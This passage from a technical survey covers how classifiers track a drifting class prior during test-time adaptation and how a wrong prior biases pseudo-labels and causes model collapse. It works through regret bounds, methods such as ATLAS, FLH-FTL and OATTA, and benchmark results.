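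$$n^* = \left(\frac{2v}{\delta^2}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad \text{error} \approx 1.09\,(v\delta)^{1/3}.$$

The error therefore grows with the cube root of the drift rate. If the prior drifts eight times faster, the best window is a quarter as long and the error doubles. Correcting for classifier mistakes by inverting the confusion matrix raises $v$. With the recalls of 90% and 80% from the earlier two-class example, $v$ rises from 0.09 to about 0.40, so the best window is about 150 images and the error is 6.4 points.

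In *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) tested windows of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 images on CIFAR-10 streams of 100,000 images. In one stream, dogs fell steadily from 55% to 5% while cats rose from 5% to 55%. For this drift, the formula gives a best window of about 2,600 images, even with perfect labels. Consistent with this, the classification error was 10.2% with the 100-image window and 9.5% with the other two.

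Other streams switched abruptly between the dog-heavy and the cat-heavy mix. When they switched every 10,000 images, a window of 1,000 gave an error of 7.8%, compared with 11.6% without adaptation. When they switched every 1,000 images, the same window gave 11.2%, because just after each switch it was still full of images from the previous mix. With a window of 100 and a switch every 100 images, the error was 12.2%, which is worse than without adaptation.

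Choosing a good fixed window thus requires knowing in advance how fast the prior changes. On 58,437 computer science abstracts from 23 categories, ordered by submission date, all three windows did worse than an average over the whole history. The error was 30.1% with the shortest window, 25.6% with the whole-history average, and 27.2% with the unadapted classifier. A window of 100 abstracts contains only about four per category, which is too few to estimate the prior reliably.

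### Regret and total variation

The theory of online learning offers ways to adapt without knowing the drift rate. It measures a method by its regret, the extra loss it suffers compared with some benchmark over $T$ rounds. In each round the method receives one or a few inputs and predicts their classes. Write $h_t$ for the classifier it uses in round $t$, and $L_t(h)$ for the expected loss of a classifier $h$ on that round's distribution. Static regret compares the method with the best single classifier for the whole stream:

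$$\text{Reg}_{\text{static}} = \sum_{t=1}^T L_t(h_t) - \min_h \sum_{t=1}^T L_t(h).$$

Dynamic regret compares it with the best classifier for each round:

$$\text{Reg}_{\text{dynamic}} = \sum_{t=1}^T L_t(h_t) - \sum_{t=1}^T \min_h L_t(h).$$

The difference is large on a changing stream. In the CIFAR-10 test with a switch every 10,000 images, the best fixed correction had an error of 10.2%, compared with 7.8% for the 1,000-image window. A method could therefore have zero static regret on this stream and still be far from the best achievable accuracy.

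No method can keep dynamic regret low if the prior jumps unpredictably in every round. Bounds on dynamic regret therefore depend on how much the prior moves in total. The usual measure is the total variation,

$$V_T = \sum_{t=2}^T \sum_y |q_t(y) - q_{t-1}(y)|,$$

where $q_t$ is the class prior in round $t$. The camera-trap study measured change between intervals in the same way, but averaged it over the record where $V_T$ adds it up. In the window example, one class loses 0.0005 per image and the others gain as much, so $V_T$ grows by 0.001 per image and reaches 1 after 1,000 images.

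The window calculation tells us what dynamic regret to expect. The average drift per round is $V_T/T$, so a well-chosen window has an error of order $(V_T/T)^{1/3}$ in each round. If the extra loss is proportional to the error in the prior, the sum over $T$ rounds is

$$T\left(\frac{V_T}{T}\right)^{1/3} = V_T^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

When the prior stays constant, we can average over the whole history. The error after $t$ rounds is then of order $1/\sqrt t$, and the errors over $T$ rounds add up to order $\sqrt T$.

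### Estimating the loss without labels

Online learning normally requires the loss after each prediction, which can't be computed without labels. Wu and colleagues showed that under label shift, a single prediction is enough for an unbiased estimate of the loss. They apply the inverted confusion matrix to one image at a time. In the two-class example, an image that the classifier labels A gives an estimated share for A of (1 − 0.2)/0.7, or 114%, and an image it labels B gives −29%. Neither is a possible share, but if the classifier labels 34% of images A, the estimates average to the correct 20%. Weighting a classifier's held-out error in each class by these estimated shares gives an estimate of its current error rate.

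The main method of Wu and colleagues corrects the classifier's predictions for an assumed prior. After each image, it moves that prior a small step in the direction that lowers the estimated error. They prove a static regret of order $\sqrt T$ if the error rate is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the assumed prior, which was approximately true in their measurements. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, object that this condition can hardly hold exactly, because the corrected classifier picks the most probable class, which makes its error change in jumps as the assumed prior varies.

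In the CIFAR-10 tests, the better of two versions of the method matched or beat the best fixed correction in every changing stream, so it was safer than any single window. But it adapted slowly, and with a switch every 10,000 images its error was 10.1%, compared with 7.8% for the 1,000-image window.

### Many step sizes at once

Bai and colleagues update the classifier's parameters $\theta$ and leave prior correction out. Under label shift, the loss on the current stream is a weighted sum of the losses on each class, and labelled training-type data are enough to measure those:

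$$L_t(\theta) = \sum_k q_t(k)\,L_0^k(\theta).$$

Here $L_0^k$ is the average loss on the original examples of class $k$. Only the weights $q_t(k)$ change, and the method estimates them from each round's unlabelled inputs using the inverted confusion matrix. The resulting loss estimate is unbiased if there are enough labelled data to neglect the error in the confusion matrix and the class losses. Because an estimated weight can be negative, the estimated loss need not be convex. Its expected value is convex for a model such as logistic regression, and Bai and colleagues prove that this suffices.

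The predictions used to estimate the prior always come from the original, frozen classifier, because the updated classifier's confusion matrix changes with every step.

The size of the gradient steps now controls the same trade-off as the window did. Larger steps track changes faster but average out less noise. The best step size is proportional to $(V_T/T)^{1/3}$, which is not known in advance and cannot be measured directly from unlabelled data. ATLAS, the method of Bai and colleagues, therefore runs several learners in parallel, each with twice the step size of the one before. Nine learners are enough for 10,000 rounds. The final model is a weighted average of the learners' models, with weights that shrink exponentially with each learner's estimated loss so far. The dynamic regret is of order $V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, or $\sqrt T$ if the prior barely moves, and the method does not require knowing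 $V_T$.

A variant called ATLAS-ADA also uses a guess about the next round's prior, based for instance on the known period of a repeating shift. In a simulated stream whose class proportions switched back and forth every few rounds, with 100 inputs per round, this reduced the error from 4.3% to 3.4%. Good guesses improve the guarantee, and bad guesses do not change its order.

### Tracking the prior as a regression problem

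Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, return to prior correction and separate tracking the prior from classification. Applying the inverted confusion matrix to the classifier's probabilities for one input gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the current prior. Predicting the next value of a changing quantity from such noisy observations is called online regression, and good algorithms for it already exist. The method works with any classifier, including a random forest, because it doesn't require the loss to be convex in the classifier's parameters.

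The exponents again follow from the window calculation. The best regression algorithms keep the sum of squared errors at order $T^{1/3}V_T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, which is $T$ times the squared window error $(V_T/T)^{2/3}$. If the loss rises by at most $G$ per unit of error in the prior, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\text{Reg}_{\text{dynamic}} \le G\sum_t \|\hat q_t - q_t\| \le G\sqrt{T \sum_t \|\hat q_t - q_t\|^2},$$

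which is of order $V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Baby and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this order in the worst case, except for logarithmic factors.

The FLH-FTL algorithm keeps running averages that began at different times and gives more weight to those that have recently predicted well. After a sudden change, the newer averages get most of the weight. The older ones get most of it when the stream is stable, because they are less noisy.

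Both groups tested their methods on CIFAR-10 with ten images per round. Bai and colleagues ran 10,000 rounds, while Baby and colleagues ran 1,000. In the "sudden" streams, the prior switches between two class mixes at random times. In the "gradual" streams, it moves steadily from one mix to the other in Bai and colleagues' study and follows a sine wave in Baby and colleagues' study. The table gives classification errors in percent.

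| Method | Bai and colleagues, gradual | Bai and colleagues, sudden | Baby and colleagues, gradual | Baby and colleagues, sudden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 20.8 | 20.8 | 16 | 16 |
| Average over whole history | 17.4 | 17.1 | 11 | 11 |
| Fixed window | 15.8 | 17.0 | 11 | 11 |
| Gradient steps on the assumed prior | 18.5 | 17.7 | 13 | 16 |
| Gradient steps on the model, one step size | 15.5 | 15.9 | 14 | 14 |
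| ATLAS | 15.8 | 15.0 | 13 | 13 |
| FLH-FTL | – | – | 11 | 10 |
| Correction with the true prior | – | – | 5.8 | 5.4 |

In the first study, running several step sizes reduced the error by about a point when the prior changed suddenly, but increased it slightly when the change was steady. In the second, ATLAS did worse than a plain average over the whole history. The most likely reason is that Baby and colleagues deliberately held out fewer labelled examples, and ATLAS trains on those examples throughout the stream. When they increased the held-out set, the other methods improved while FLH-FTL stayed about the same. The shorter stream may also have given ATLAS too little time to find a good step size.

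FLH-FTL beat the fixed window only when the class proportions changed suddenly, with a squared error in the prior of 0.17 against 0.25. When the proportions followed a sine wave, both scored 0.13. Knowing the true prior would have nearly halved the error of the best tracker (last row of the table), which matters more than the difference between the trackers. Most of that gap is probably unavoidable for a method that sees ten images per round and has to predict before a change becomes visible.

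### Newer estimators for streams

Papers from 2025 and 2026 propose lighter methods but offer little evidence that these track a changing class prior better. Zhang and colleagues leave applying LEIP to streams for future work.

Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, turn expectation-maximisation into an online method, online-FMAPLS. After each image, it corrects the classifier's probabilities for the current prior and moves the prior slightly towards the result. A larger constant $c$ makes these moves smaller, so the estimates converge more slowly but are more accurate. Choosing $c$ therefore involves the same trade-off as choosing the window size.

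In one test on CIFAR-100, the rarest class had a tenth as many training images as the most common, and the test data had a different, steeper imbalance. Hu and Barria compared the estimated and true priors using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect estimate. Their online method reached 0.108, compared with 0.145 for the inverted confusion matrix and 0.190 for ordinary batch expectation-maximisation. But accuracy after correction was slightly lower with the online method (63.1%) than with the batch algorithm (63.4%). The test prior was also constant, so the experiment measures how well the method converges but gives little evidence of how well it tracks a changing prior. In addition, the published update rule includes the true label of the previous image, which an unlabelled stream doesn't provide.

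*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (Alsulaimawi, 2026) presents OBIL, which handles two classes. OBIL tracks the class prior with an exponential moving average, which gives each new estimate a weight $\alpha$ and shrinks the weights of all older ones by a factor of $1-\alpha$. Each estimate combines the corrected probability for the current input with a count of recent inputs that look more like the rare class than the common one. A cap limits how far the prior can move in one step.

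Alsulaimawi states that with $\alpha$ of order $\sqrt\delta$ the tracking error is at most of order $\sqrt\delta$, which would be better than the cube root. This is doubtful, because the sampling noise of a moving average with that $\alpha$ shrinks only with the fourth root of $\delta$, although its lag is about $\sqrt\delta$. For a class at 10% that drifts by 0.0005 percentage points per image, the lag would be 0.2 points and the noise 1.0 point, even with perfect labels. The count of recent inputs is also biased because it uses predicted labels instead of true ones.

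### A prior that depends on the previous label

All these trackers treat the labels within a round as independent draws from the current prior. When classes arrive in runs, as with the herd of deer, the last label is strong evidence about the next. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (Kim, Schlesinger and colleagues, 2026) describes OATTA, a method that uses this evidence to adjust the model's predictions without changing its parameters.

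OATTA keeps a transition matrix $A$, whose entry $A_{ij}$ is the estimated probability that class $j$ follows class $i$. Let $f_t$ be the model's probabilities for image $t$, $\rho$ the training prior, and $r_{t-1}$ the corrected probabilities for the previous image. The method first computes a prior for the next label and then applies ordinary prior correction:

$$\pi_t = A_{t-1}^\top r_{t-1}, \qquad r_t(k) \propto \frac{f_t(k)}{\rho(k)}\,\pi_t(k).$$

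If the training prior is unknown, OATTA assumes that it was uniform.

Suppose that the next image shows a deer 90% of the time after a deer and 40% of the time after a fox, and that the previous image was a deer with probability 0.8. The prior for the next image is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80 for deer and 0.20 for fox. If that image is blurred and the model gives it a probability of 0.4 for deer and 0.6 for fox, and deer and foxes were equally common in the training data, the corrected probability of deer is 0.32/(0.32 + 0.12), or 0.73.

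The matrix comes from a running table of transitions,

$$C_t = (1-\gamma w_t)\,C_{t-1} + \gamma w_t\, f_{t-1} f_t^\top, \qquad w_t = e^{-H(f_t)/\tau},$$

and dividing each row by its sum gives $A_t$. The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly new transitions replace old ones. The weight $w_t$ is small when the model's entropy $H$ is high, so doubtful images change the table little.

The averaging trade-off now applies to the matrix instead of the prior. The prior can change completely from one image to the next, but the matrix needs a long stretch of the stream to fill because it has one entry for every pair of classes, which means 100 entries for CIFAR-10 and a million for ImageNet.

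Kim and colleagues fill the table with the model's raw predictions so that the method doesn't learn from its own corrections, but this makes classification errors look like changes of class. If there are ten classes, the true label repeats with probability 0.9, and the model is right 80% of the time with errors spread evenly and independently, two successive predictions agree only 58% of the time. The same effect appears in a test where labels repeated with probability 0.7, which is 0.6 above the chance level of 0.1. The learned probability was only about 0.2 above chance. Underestimating the runs makes the correction weaker than it could be, which is safer than making it too strong.

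### Falling back when order carries no evidence

In a shuffled stream, chance patterns can enter the matrix and make predictions worse. OATTA therefore has an optional gate that asks whether the transition prior $\pi_t$ predicts the model's outputs better than a slowly moving average of past outputs, $\bar\pi_t$. For each image it computes

$$\Delta_t = \log(f_t \cdot \pi_t) - \log(f_t \cdot \bar\pi_t),$$

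and keeps a moving average $S_t$ of these differences. The final prediction mixes the corrected and original probabilities:

$$\hat r_t = \lambda_t r_t + (1-\lambda_t) f_t, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(S_t-m)/\tau}}.$$

The margin $m$ sets how much evidence the gate requires before it uses the order, and in this formula $\tau$ sets how sharply the gate switches.

Kim and colleagues tested the gate on streams of images from CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 newly collected images of the CIFAR-10 classes, and controlled how often a label repeats. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding OATTA, averaged over five base methods, including the unadapted model and TENT.

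| Probability that the label repeats | With gate | Without gate |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.15 | −3.92 |
| 0.3 | 0.00 | −3.27 |
| 0.5 | +0.64 | −0.94 |
| 0.7 | +1.57 | +2.72 |
| 0.9 | +3.73 | +8.01 |
| 0.98 | +6.35 | +12.23 |

The gate removes nearly all the harm on random streams and about half the gain on strongly ordered ones. Without the gate, the method helps only when labels repeat more than half the time.

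The natural streams came from camera traps, motion sensors, sleep recordings and the tweets of individual users. On these streams, OATTA raised the accuracy of the unadapted models by an average of 1.5 points without the gate and 1.4 points with it. A ResNet50 on the Caltech Camera Traps gained 1.8 points from a base of 54.3%. Without the gate, OATTA improved 72 of 75 combinations of dataset, model and base method.

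It is unclear how much of the gain on natural streams comes from order. If most of a camera's images show deer, every row of the matrix will give deer more weight, and OATTA will correct for the lasting prior as well. None of the base methods was a simple prior tracker such as a moving average, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. The controlled streams don't have this problem, because their classes were balanced overall. The gate returns to the model's original output rather than one corrected for $\bar\pi_t$, so it discards a useful correction on a stream with a lasting label shift in random order.

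OATTA also needs a sufficiently accurate base model. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images presented in runs, the gain shrank as the base model's accuracy fell, and disappeared at about 48%. A less accurate model mostly fills the matrix with errors. The method also assumes that successive images are independent given their labels. In a run of near-identical pictures, the transition prior will reinforce any mistake that the model repeats.

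### What each method has to store

Test-time adaptation normally works without the training data, so what a method must store can determine whether it is usable. The table omits labelled data that a method needs only once, before deployment, to measure the confusion matrix or calibrate the model.

| Method | Kept from training | Kept from the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Average or fixed window | Training prior, confusion matrix | A running average, or the estimates in the window |
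| Gradient steps on the assumed prior | Training prior, confusion matrix, labelled held-out data | The current assumed prior |
| ATLAS | Labelled data, original classifier, confusion matrix | One set of model parameters and a weight per step size |
| FLH-FTL | Training prior, confusion matrix | Several running averages and their weights |
| Online-FMAPLS | Training prior | The current prior and one further number per class |
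| OBIL | Ratio of the two classes in training | The current prior and a window of recent predictions |
| OATTA | Training prior, if known | The transition matrix and a few vectors |

ATLAS needs the most stored data, because every gradient step uses labelled examples. Bai and colleagues suggest storing a small representative subset when memory is limited. FLH-FTL has a guarantee of the same order but needs only a matrix and a vector from training, so it suits a deployed model better, as long as the confusion matrix measured before deployment still describes the classifier's mistakes.

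## How a wrong class prior biases pseudo-labels

The trackers described so far use a fixed classifier's outputs, so later data can correct a bad estimate of the class prior. Self-training removes this safeguard because a wrong prior produces wrong pseudo-labels, and training on them carries the error into the model's next pseudo-labels.

### A constant error in the log-odds

The log-odds of two classes are the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If we apply prior correction to classes $i$ and $j$ and divide one result by the other, the normalising sum cancels:

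$$\log\frac{q(i|x)}{q(j|x)} = \log\frac{p(i|x)}{p(j|x)} + \log\frac{q(i)/p(i)}{q(j)/p(j)}.$$

The last term does not depend on the input, so a calibrated classifier that keeps its training prior under label shift has log-odds that are wrong by the same amount for every image. In logistic regression, correcting for the wrong share of events changes only the intercept (King and Zeng, 2001, *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*). For many classes, *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) adds a constant to each class's logit, the score before conversion to a probability. Each constant is the logarithm of the ratio of the new class weight to the old prior.

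Suppose a single feature $x$ is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is +1 for positives and −1 for negatives. A classifier built for equal class shares has log-odds of $2x$ and labels an input positive when $x$ is above 0. If 90% of the stream is positive, the correct log-odds are $2x + \ln 9$, or about $2x + 2.20$. This correction raises the probability of "positive" from 0.98 to 0.998 at $x = 2$ and from 0.02 to 0.14 at $x = -2$, so neither label changes. At $x = -0.5$ the probability rises from 0.27 to 0.77, and the label flips from negative to positive.

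The right threshold is $-\ln 9/2$, or about −1.10, so the wrong prior changes labels only between −1.10 and 0. This interval holds 16.5% of the stream. The equal-share classifier labels all of it negative, although 77% of it is positive. Kazakos (1974), in *Optimal Design of an Unsupervised Adaptive Classifier with Unknown Priors*, gives the cost of a wrong prior as an integral over this region $R$:

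$$\text{extra error} = \int_R \left|\pi f_+(x) - (1-\pi) f_-(x)\right| dx,$$

where $\pi$ is the true share of positives, and $f_+$ and $f_-$ are the densities of the two classes. In the example, the interval holds positives worth 12.7% of the stream and negatives worth 3.8%. The extra error is the difference, 8.9 points, which raises the error from 7.0% to 15.9%.

Adding a constant to the log-odds corrects only the prior. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) notes that one constant per class is not enough when the model was miscalibrated before the shift. If an over-confident model had log-odds of $4x$ instead of $2x$, adding 2.20 would move the threshold only to −0.55, not to −1.10.

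### Errors concentrate in the rare class

The equal-share classifier gets 15.9% of the pseudo-labels wrong, and most of these errors are among the inputs it labels negative. It labels 77% of the stream positive, and only 2% of these labels are wrong. But 63% of the inputs it labels negative are really positive, so a model trained on these pseudo-labels learns the negative class mostly from positive inputs.

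The table shows what happens at three thresholds, and when every input gets the label "positive".

| Assumed share of positives | Threshold | Labelled positive | Error | Positives found | Negatives found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 77.3% | 15.9% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 90% (true share) | −1.10 | 93.8% | 7.0% | 98.2% | 46.1% |
| 98.8% | −2.20 | 98.8% | 8.9% | 99.9% | 11.5% |
| 100% | none | 100% | 10.0% | 100% | 0% |

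Even with the right threshold, the classifier identifies fewer than half of the negatives. This threshold minimises total errors by assigning most doubtful inputs to the common class, so the classifier labels 93.8% of the stream positive when the true share is 90%.

### Feeding hard pseudo-labels back as the prior

Repeatedly counting the pseudo-labels, using their shares as the new prior, and relabelling the stream overshoots the true share of 90% positives. If the classes are first assumed to be equally common, the first count gives 77% positives. Using 77% as the prior lowers the threshold to −0.61 and raises the count to 89%. The next two rounds give 93% and 95%, and the estimate eventually settles at 98.8%, where the classifier labels 89% of the negatives as positive. Starting from the true prior would not help, because the first count would already be 93.8%.

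Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the error at the end of the loop is 8.9%, well below the uncorrected classifier's 15.9%. Meanwhile, the average of the two recalls has fallen from 84% to 56%.

Engineers studied this loop long before test-time adaptation. Davisson and Schwartz (1970), in *Analysis of a decision-directed receiver with unknown priors*, analysed a signal detector that estimates the frequency of each signal from its own past decisions. They showed that the estimate can run away to 0 or 1, and is certain to when the signal is too weak relative to the noise. They found a runaway quite unlikely at moderate signal strength.

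In the two-class example, the loop has a resting point below 100% only if the classifier is strong enough. Moving the class means from ±1 to ±0.9 would raise the classifier's error at equal shares from 15.9% to 18.4%, and that resting point would disappear. With means at ±1, the estimate returns to 98.8% after small disturbances, but from anywhere above about 99.6% it goes on to 100%. Short windows make a jump past 99.6% likely. At the resting point, 64 independent inputs contain no negative pseudo-label about 46% of the time. If those inputs alone set the prior, the negative class would get a prior of zero, and prior correction would never predict it again.

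Kazakos explains why the loop settles in the wrong place. Let $r_+(s)$ and $r_-(s)$ be the shares of positives and negatives that the classifier labels positive when it assumes a prior of $s$. The loop stops where

$$s = \pi\, r_+(s) + (1-\pi)\, r_-(s),$$

and the solution is in general not $\pi$. Kazakos's remedy is to compare the count with the share we would expect if $s$ were correct, $s\,r_+(s) + (1-s)\,r_-(s)$. The difference between them is

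$$(\pi - s)\,\bigl(r_+(s) - r_-(s)\bigr),$$

which is zero only at the true prior, as long as the classifier separates the classes at all. At an assumed 50%, we expect 50% positives and count 77.3%. The gap of 27.3 points, divided by 0.841 − 0.159, gives the missing 40 points. Kazakos and Davisson (1980), in *An improved decision-directed detector*, developed corrected estimates of this kind for several classes. The correction needs the same knowledge as inverting a confusion matrix, but for every threshold that the classifier might use.

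### Averaging probabilities instead

Expectation-maximisation avoids the overshoot by averaging the corrected probabilities instead of counting labels. Averaging splits each doubtful input between the classes instead of assigning it wholly to the common one. If the probabilities are calibrated, the true prior is a fixed point of this update. In the example, with unlimited data, successive averages are 72%, 81%, 86% and 88%, approaching 90% from below.

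Keeping only confident predictions brings the bias back. Alsulaimawi warns that confident pseudo-labels under-count the rare class, because the model is seldom confident about it. Suppose the classifier in the example has the correct prior and keeps only labels with a probability above 0.9. It keeps 79% of the stream, and the share of the rare negative class falls from 10% to 1.6%, even though every probability is correct. Alsulaimawi's method interrupts the loop by counting recent inputs with a fixed threshold, but in this example the count would stay at 77%.

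Averaging a model's outputs also fails when images change in appearance. In *CAMA*, Kang and Guo (2026) study models that match images to text descriptions of the classes. They point out that the average output on corrupted images mixes the true class proportions with a bias from the corruption. When they used this average as a target for adaptation, accuracy fell sharply.

### How parameter updates close the loop

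A self-training model need not estimate a prior explicitly for any of this to happen. Let the example classifier have log-odds of $2x + b$, where $b$ is a parameter that it learns. Under the usual cross-entropy loss with hard pseudo-labels, the gradient for $b$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \text{average probability of positive} - \text{share of positive pseudo-labels}.$$

At $b = 0$ this difference is 0.72 − 0.77, so training raises $b$, which is the right direction. At the correct value of 2.20 the difference is 0.90 − 0.94, so training keeps raising $b$. The pseudo-label share stays above the average probability from there on, so the updates never reverse, although they get smaller, and the model eventually labels nearly every input positive. This is worse than the counting loop, which stopped at 98.8%.

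Entropy minimisation pushes the same way. For two classes with log-odds $z$ and probability $p$, the gradient of the entropy is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z} = -z\,p\,(1-p).$$

Each update moves the log-odds further in the direction they already point, whether or not the prediction is right. The push is strongest at about 82% confidence and close to zero for predictions that are nearly certain or evenly balanced, so moderately confident mistakes have a strong influence. At the start, 77% of the stream pushes $b$ up and 23% pushes it down, so the common class determines the result.

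TENT has no parameter called $b$, but if its last normalisation layer feeds directly into a linear classifier, changing the layer's shift $\beta$ adds a constant to every image's log-odds. With many classes, each class influences a shared parameter roughly in proportion to how often the model predicts it. The general pseudo-label loss in the survey by Liang and colleagues makes this explicit:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[w(x)\; d\bigl(\hat y,\, p(y|x;\theta)\bigr)\right],$$

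where $\hat y$ is the pseudo-label, $d$ measures the disagreement between label and prediction, and $w$ is a weight. If all weights are equal, a class with 90% of the pseudo-labels contributes 90% of the terms.

Class imbalance causes similar trouble in semi-supervised learning, although the loss on labelled data limits it somewhat. Test-time methods have borrowed partial remedies from that field. Liang and colleagues mention one that adjusts the model's outputs by class frequency, and another that assigns each image to the nearest class centre, which they say weakens the imbalance problem. However, the nearest-centre rule implicitly assumes a uniform class prior. If we apply it to the example and repeatedly move each centre to the mean of its pseudo-labelled inputs, the negative centre drifts into the positives, in effect splitting the common class in two. The threshold settles near +0.66,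 where the error is 34%. The effect would be weaker if the classes overlapped less.

Correct labels would leave only a small bias against the rare class. King and Zeng show that logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events in small samples. For 64 examples with 10% events, their rough approximation for a simple model gives an intercept error of about −0.07. The gap between equal shares and a 90% prior is 2.20 on the same log-odds scale, so limited data is a minor part of the problem in this example.

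### Normalisation on an uneven batch

Batch normalisation changes the pseudo-labels before any learning occurs. Suppose $x$ passes through a normalisation layer. Its mean was 0 in training, where the classes had equal shares. In a large batch with 90% positives, its mean is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The layer subtracts this mean, so the classifier's threshold moves to +0.8, away from the correct −1.10. The error rises to 38%, and 80% of the negative pseudo-labels are wrong.

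The predictions nevertheless look balanced, with 52% positive. Normalisation has hidden the shift that an estimator would need to detect, so balanced predictions don't prove that a model is working well. A confusion matrix measured with the training statistics no longer applies either. Inverting the equal-share classifier's matrix on 52% positive predictions would give a prior of about 54% instead of 90%.

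### A theory of collapse

*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) defines collapse as the point at which the model stops predicting some class that still occurs in the stream. Its theory also uses two bell curves, one for class 0 and one for class 1. The model assumes equal priors and labels each input in a batch with the class whose curve fits it better. It then moves the mean and variance of each class a small step towards those of the inputs it gave that label.

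Let $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ be the true class means, $p_0$ and $p_1$ the true class shares, and $\alpha$ the step size. Let $d_t$ be the distance from the model's estimated mean of class 0 to $\mu_1$, and $\epsilon_t$ the share of inputs labelled 0 that really belong to class 1. Hoang and colleagues prove that

$$d_t - d_{t-1} \le \alpha\,p_0\left(|\mu_0-\mu_1| - \frac{d_{t-1}}{1-\epsilon_t}\right).$$

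When the right-hand side is negative, class 0 moves towards class 1. At the start, $d$ equals the full distance between the classes, so any contamination guarantees movement. After the mean has moved a quarter of the way, the bound guarantees further movement only if $\epsilon_t$ exceeds 25%. A constant rate of contamination therefore guarantees only a limited drift. For full collapse, the contamination must keep growing, as it does when each drift produces more wrong labels. Collapse is complete when $\epsilon_t$ reaches $p_1$, because class 0 then contains the whole stream.

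Hoang and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 6,000 inputs, batches of ten, and two equally common classes with means of 0 and 2. They flipped 10% of the correct positive pseudo-labels at every step. The two classes merged into one with a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, as the theory predicts. Without the flips, the model stayed accurate. The simulation shows that a modest error in one direction can be enough to cause collapse, but not that a wrong prior causes such an error, because Hoang and colleagues introduced the flips themselves. The Gaussian example shows that link, since a wrong prior shifts labels in only one direction.

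### Collapse on real images

Collapse can take longer than a normal benchmark run to appear. Hoang and colleagues ran models through the CIFAR-10-C corruptions twenty times, with images of the same class arriving in runs. RoTTA, a teacher–student method designed for such streams, began with an error of 24.6%, compared with 43.5% for the source model. By the seventh pass it was worse than the source model, and by the twentieth its error was 70.3%. On ImageNet-C its error fell from 68.3% to 61.8% and then rose to 99.6%. A method that returns to the source model after every 1,000 images stayed between 31% and 33% on CIFAR-10-C throughout. Since the images were the same on every pass, this suggests that accumulated parameter changes caused the collapse.

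CoTTA already had an error of 82.2% on the first pass. A likely reason is that it normalises over uneven batches, which Gong and colleagues found harmful on similar streams.

The collapsed RoTTA model labelled almost every animal "deer" and labelled vehicles "airplane". Hoang and colleagues found that classes with similar features in the source model were more likely to merge, which is consistent with the role of $|\mu_0-\mu_1|$ in their theory. Whether a class disappears therefore depends on its similarity to other classes as well as its frequency.

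A change in appearance can also skew the predictions, even when the true class prior stays the same. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) compared the predicted class shares before and after entropy minimisation on tissue images from different hospitals, using a model trained on images from hospital 2.

| Test images | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
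|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Tissue, hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100% |
| ImageNet-C, moderate noise | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet-C, severe fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

Both collapses began with a strong skew towards the class that later took over. Nielen and colleagues conclude that this initial skew is the root cause and that entropy minimisation amplifies it. They argue that the shift pushes images of one class across a fixed decision boundary, and adaptation then tightens the merged group as if it were one class. The model used group normalisation, which doesn't depend on the other images in the batch, so uneven batch statistics can't explain the result.

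At hospital 4, however, entropy minimisation reduced the skew, so a moderate bias does not always reinforce itself. Entropy is lower when few images lie near the boundary, so if the classes remain well separated, adaptation can move the features until the boundary falls in the gap between the classes. The Gaussian example has no such gap. Four cases are too few to show how large the initial skew can be before adaptation makes it worse.

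Kang and Guo prove a related result for models that match images to text. Corruption makes the features of different images more alike. If they become similar enough, the class whose text lies closest to their common direction ranks first for every image. Once that has happened, the average probability of this class, $\bar p_{k^*}$, satisfies

$$\bar p_{k^*} \ge e^{-L_{\text{ent}}},$$

where $L_{\text{ent}}$ is the average entropy of the predictions. Reducing the entropy from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the guaranteed share from 61% to 90%. This result describes the last stage of collapse, because the hard predictions already agree before it applies.

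*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) instead attributes collapse to large, noisy gradients from unreliable images, and proposes leaving out images with high entropy. This filter does not remove confident errors, such as a foggy image that the model labels "geyser" with high confidence. The two accounts could both be right if noisy gradients trigger some collapses and an existing skew determines which class comes to dominate the predictions, but the measurements from Nielen and colleagues suggest that the skew comes first in the cases they examined.

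The accuracy of the source model matters under either account. *ZeroSiam* (2025) reports that entropy minimisation is more likely to take shortcuts with weaker models, either inflating all the logits or aligning them with one dominant class. Inflating the logits makes a model more confident without changing its labels, which damages the calibration that soft estimates of the prior depend on.

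## Balanced targets and true class proportions in self-training

Prior correction favours the common classes, because a doubtful image is more likely to belong to one of them. Methods that protect self-training from collapse instead balance the classes by limiting how much the common ones contribute to learning. The two don't conflict, because prior correction applies to the final decision about an image and balancing to the model update.

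In the bell-curve example, 90% of the stream is positive. If we weight each positive by 1/0.9 and each negative by 1/0.1, both classes contribute equally to the loss. Given correct labels, the model then learns log-odds of $2x$, which are right for equally common classes. To classify this stream most accurately, we still have to add the prior correction of 2.20, which reduces the error from 15.9% to 7.0%. ODS uses the same estimated prior for the weights and the correction.

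### When to multiply and when to divide

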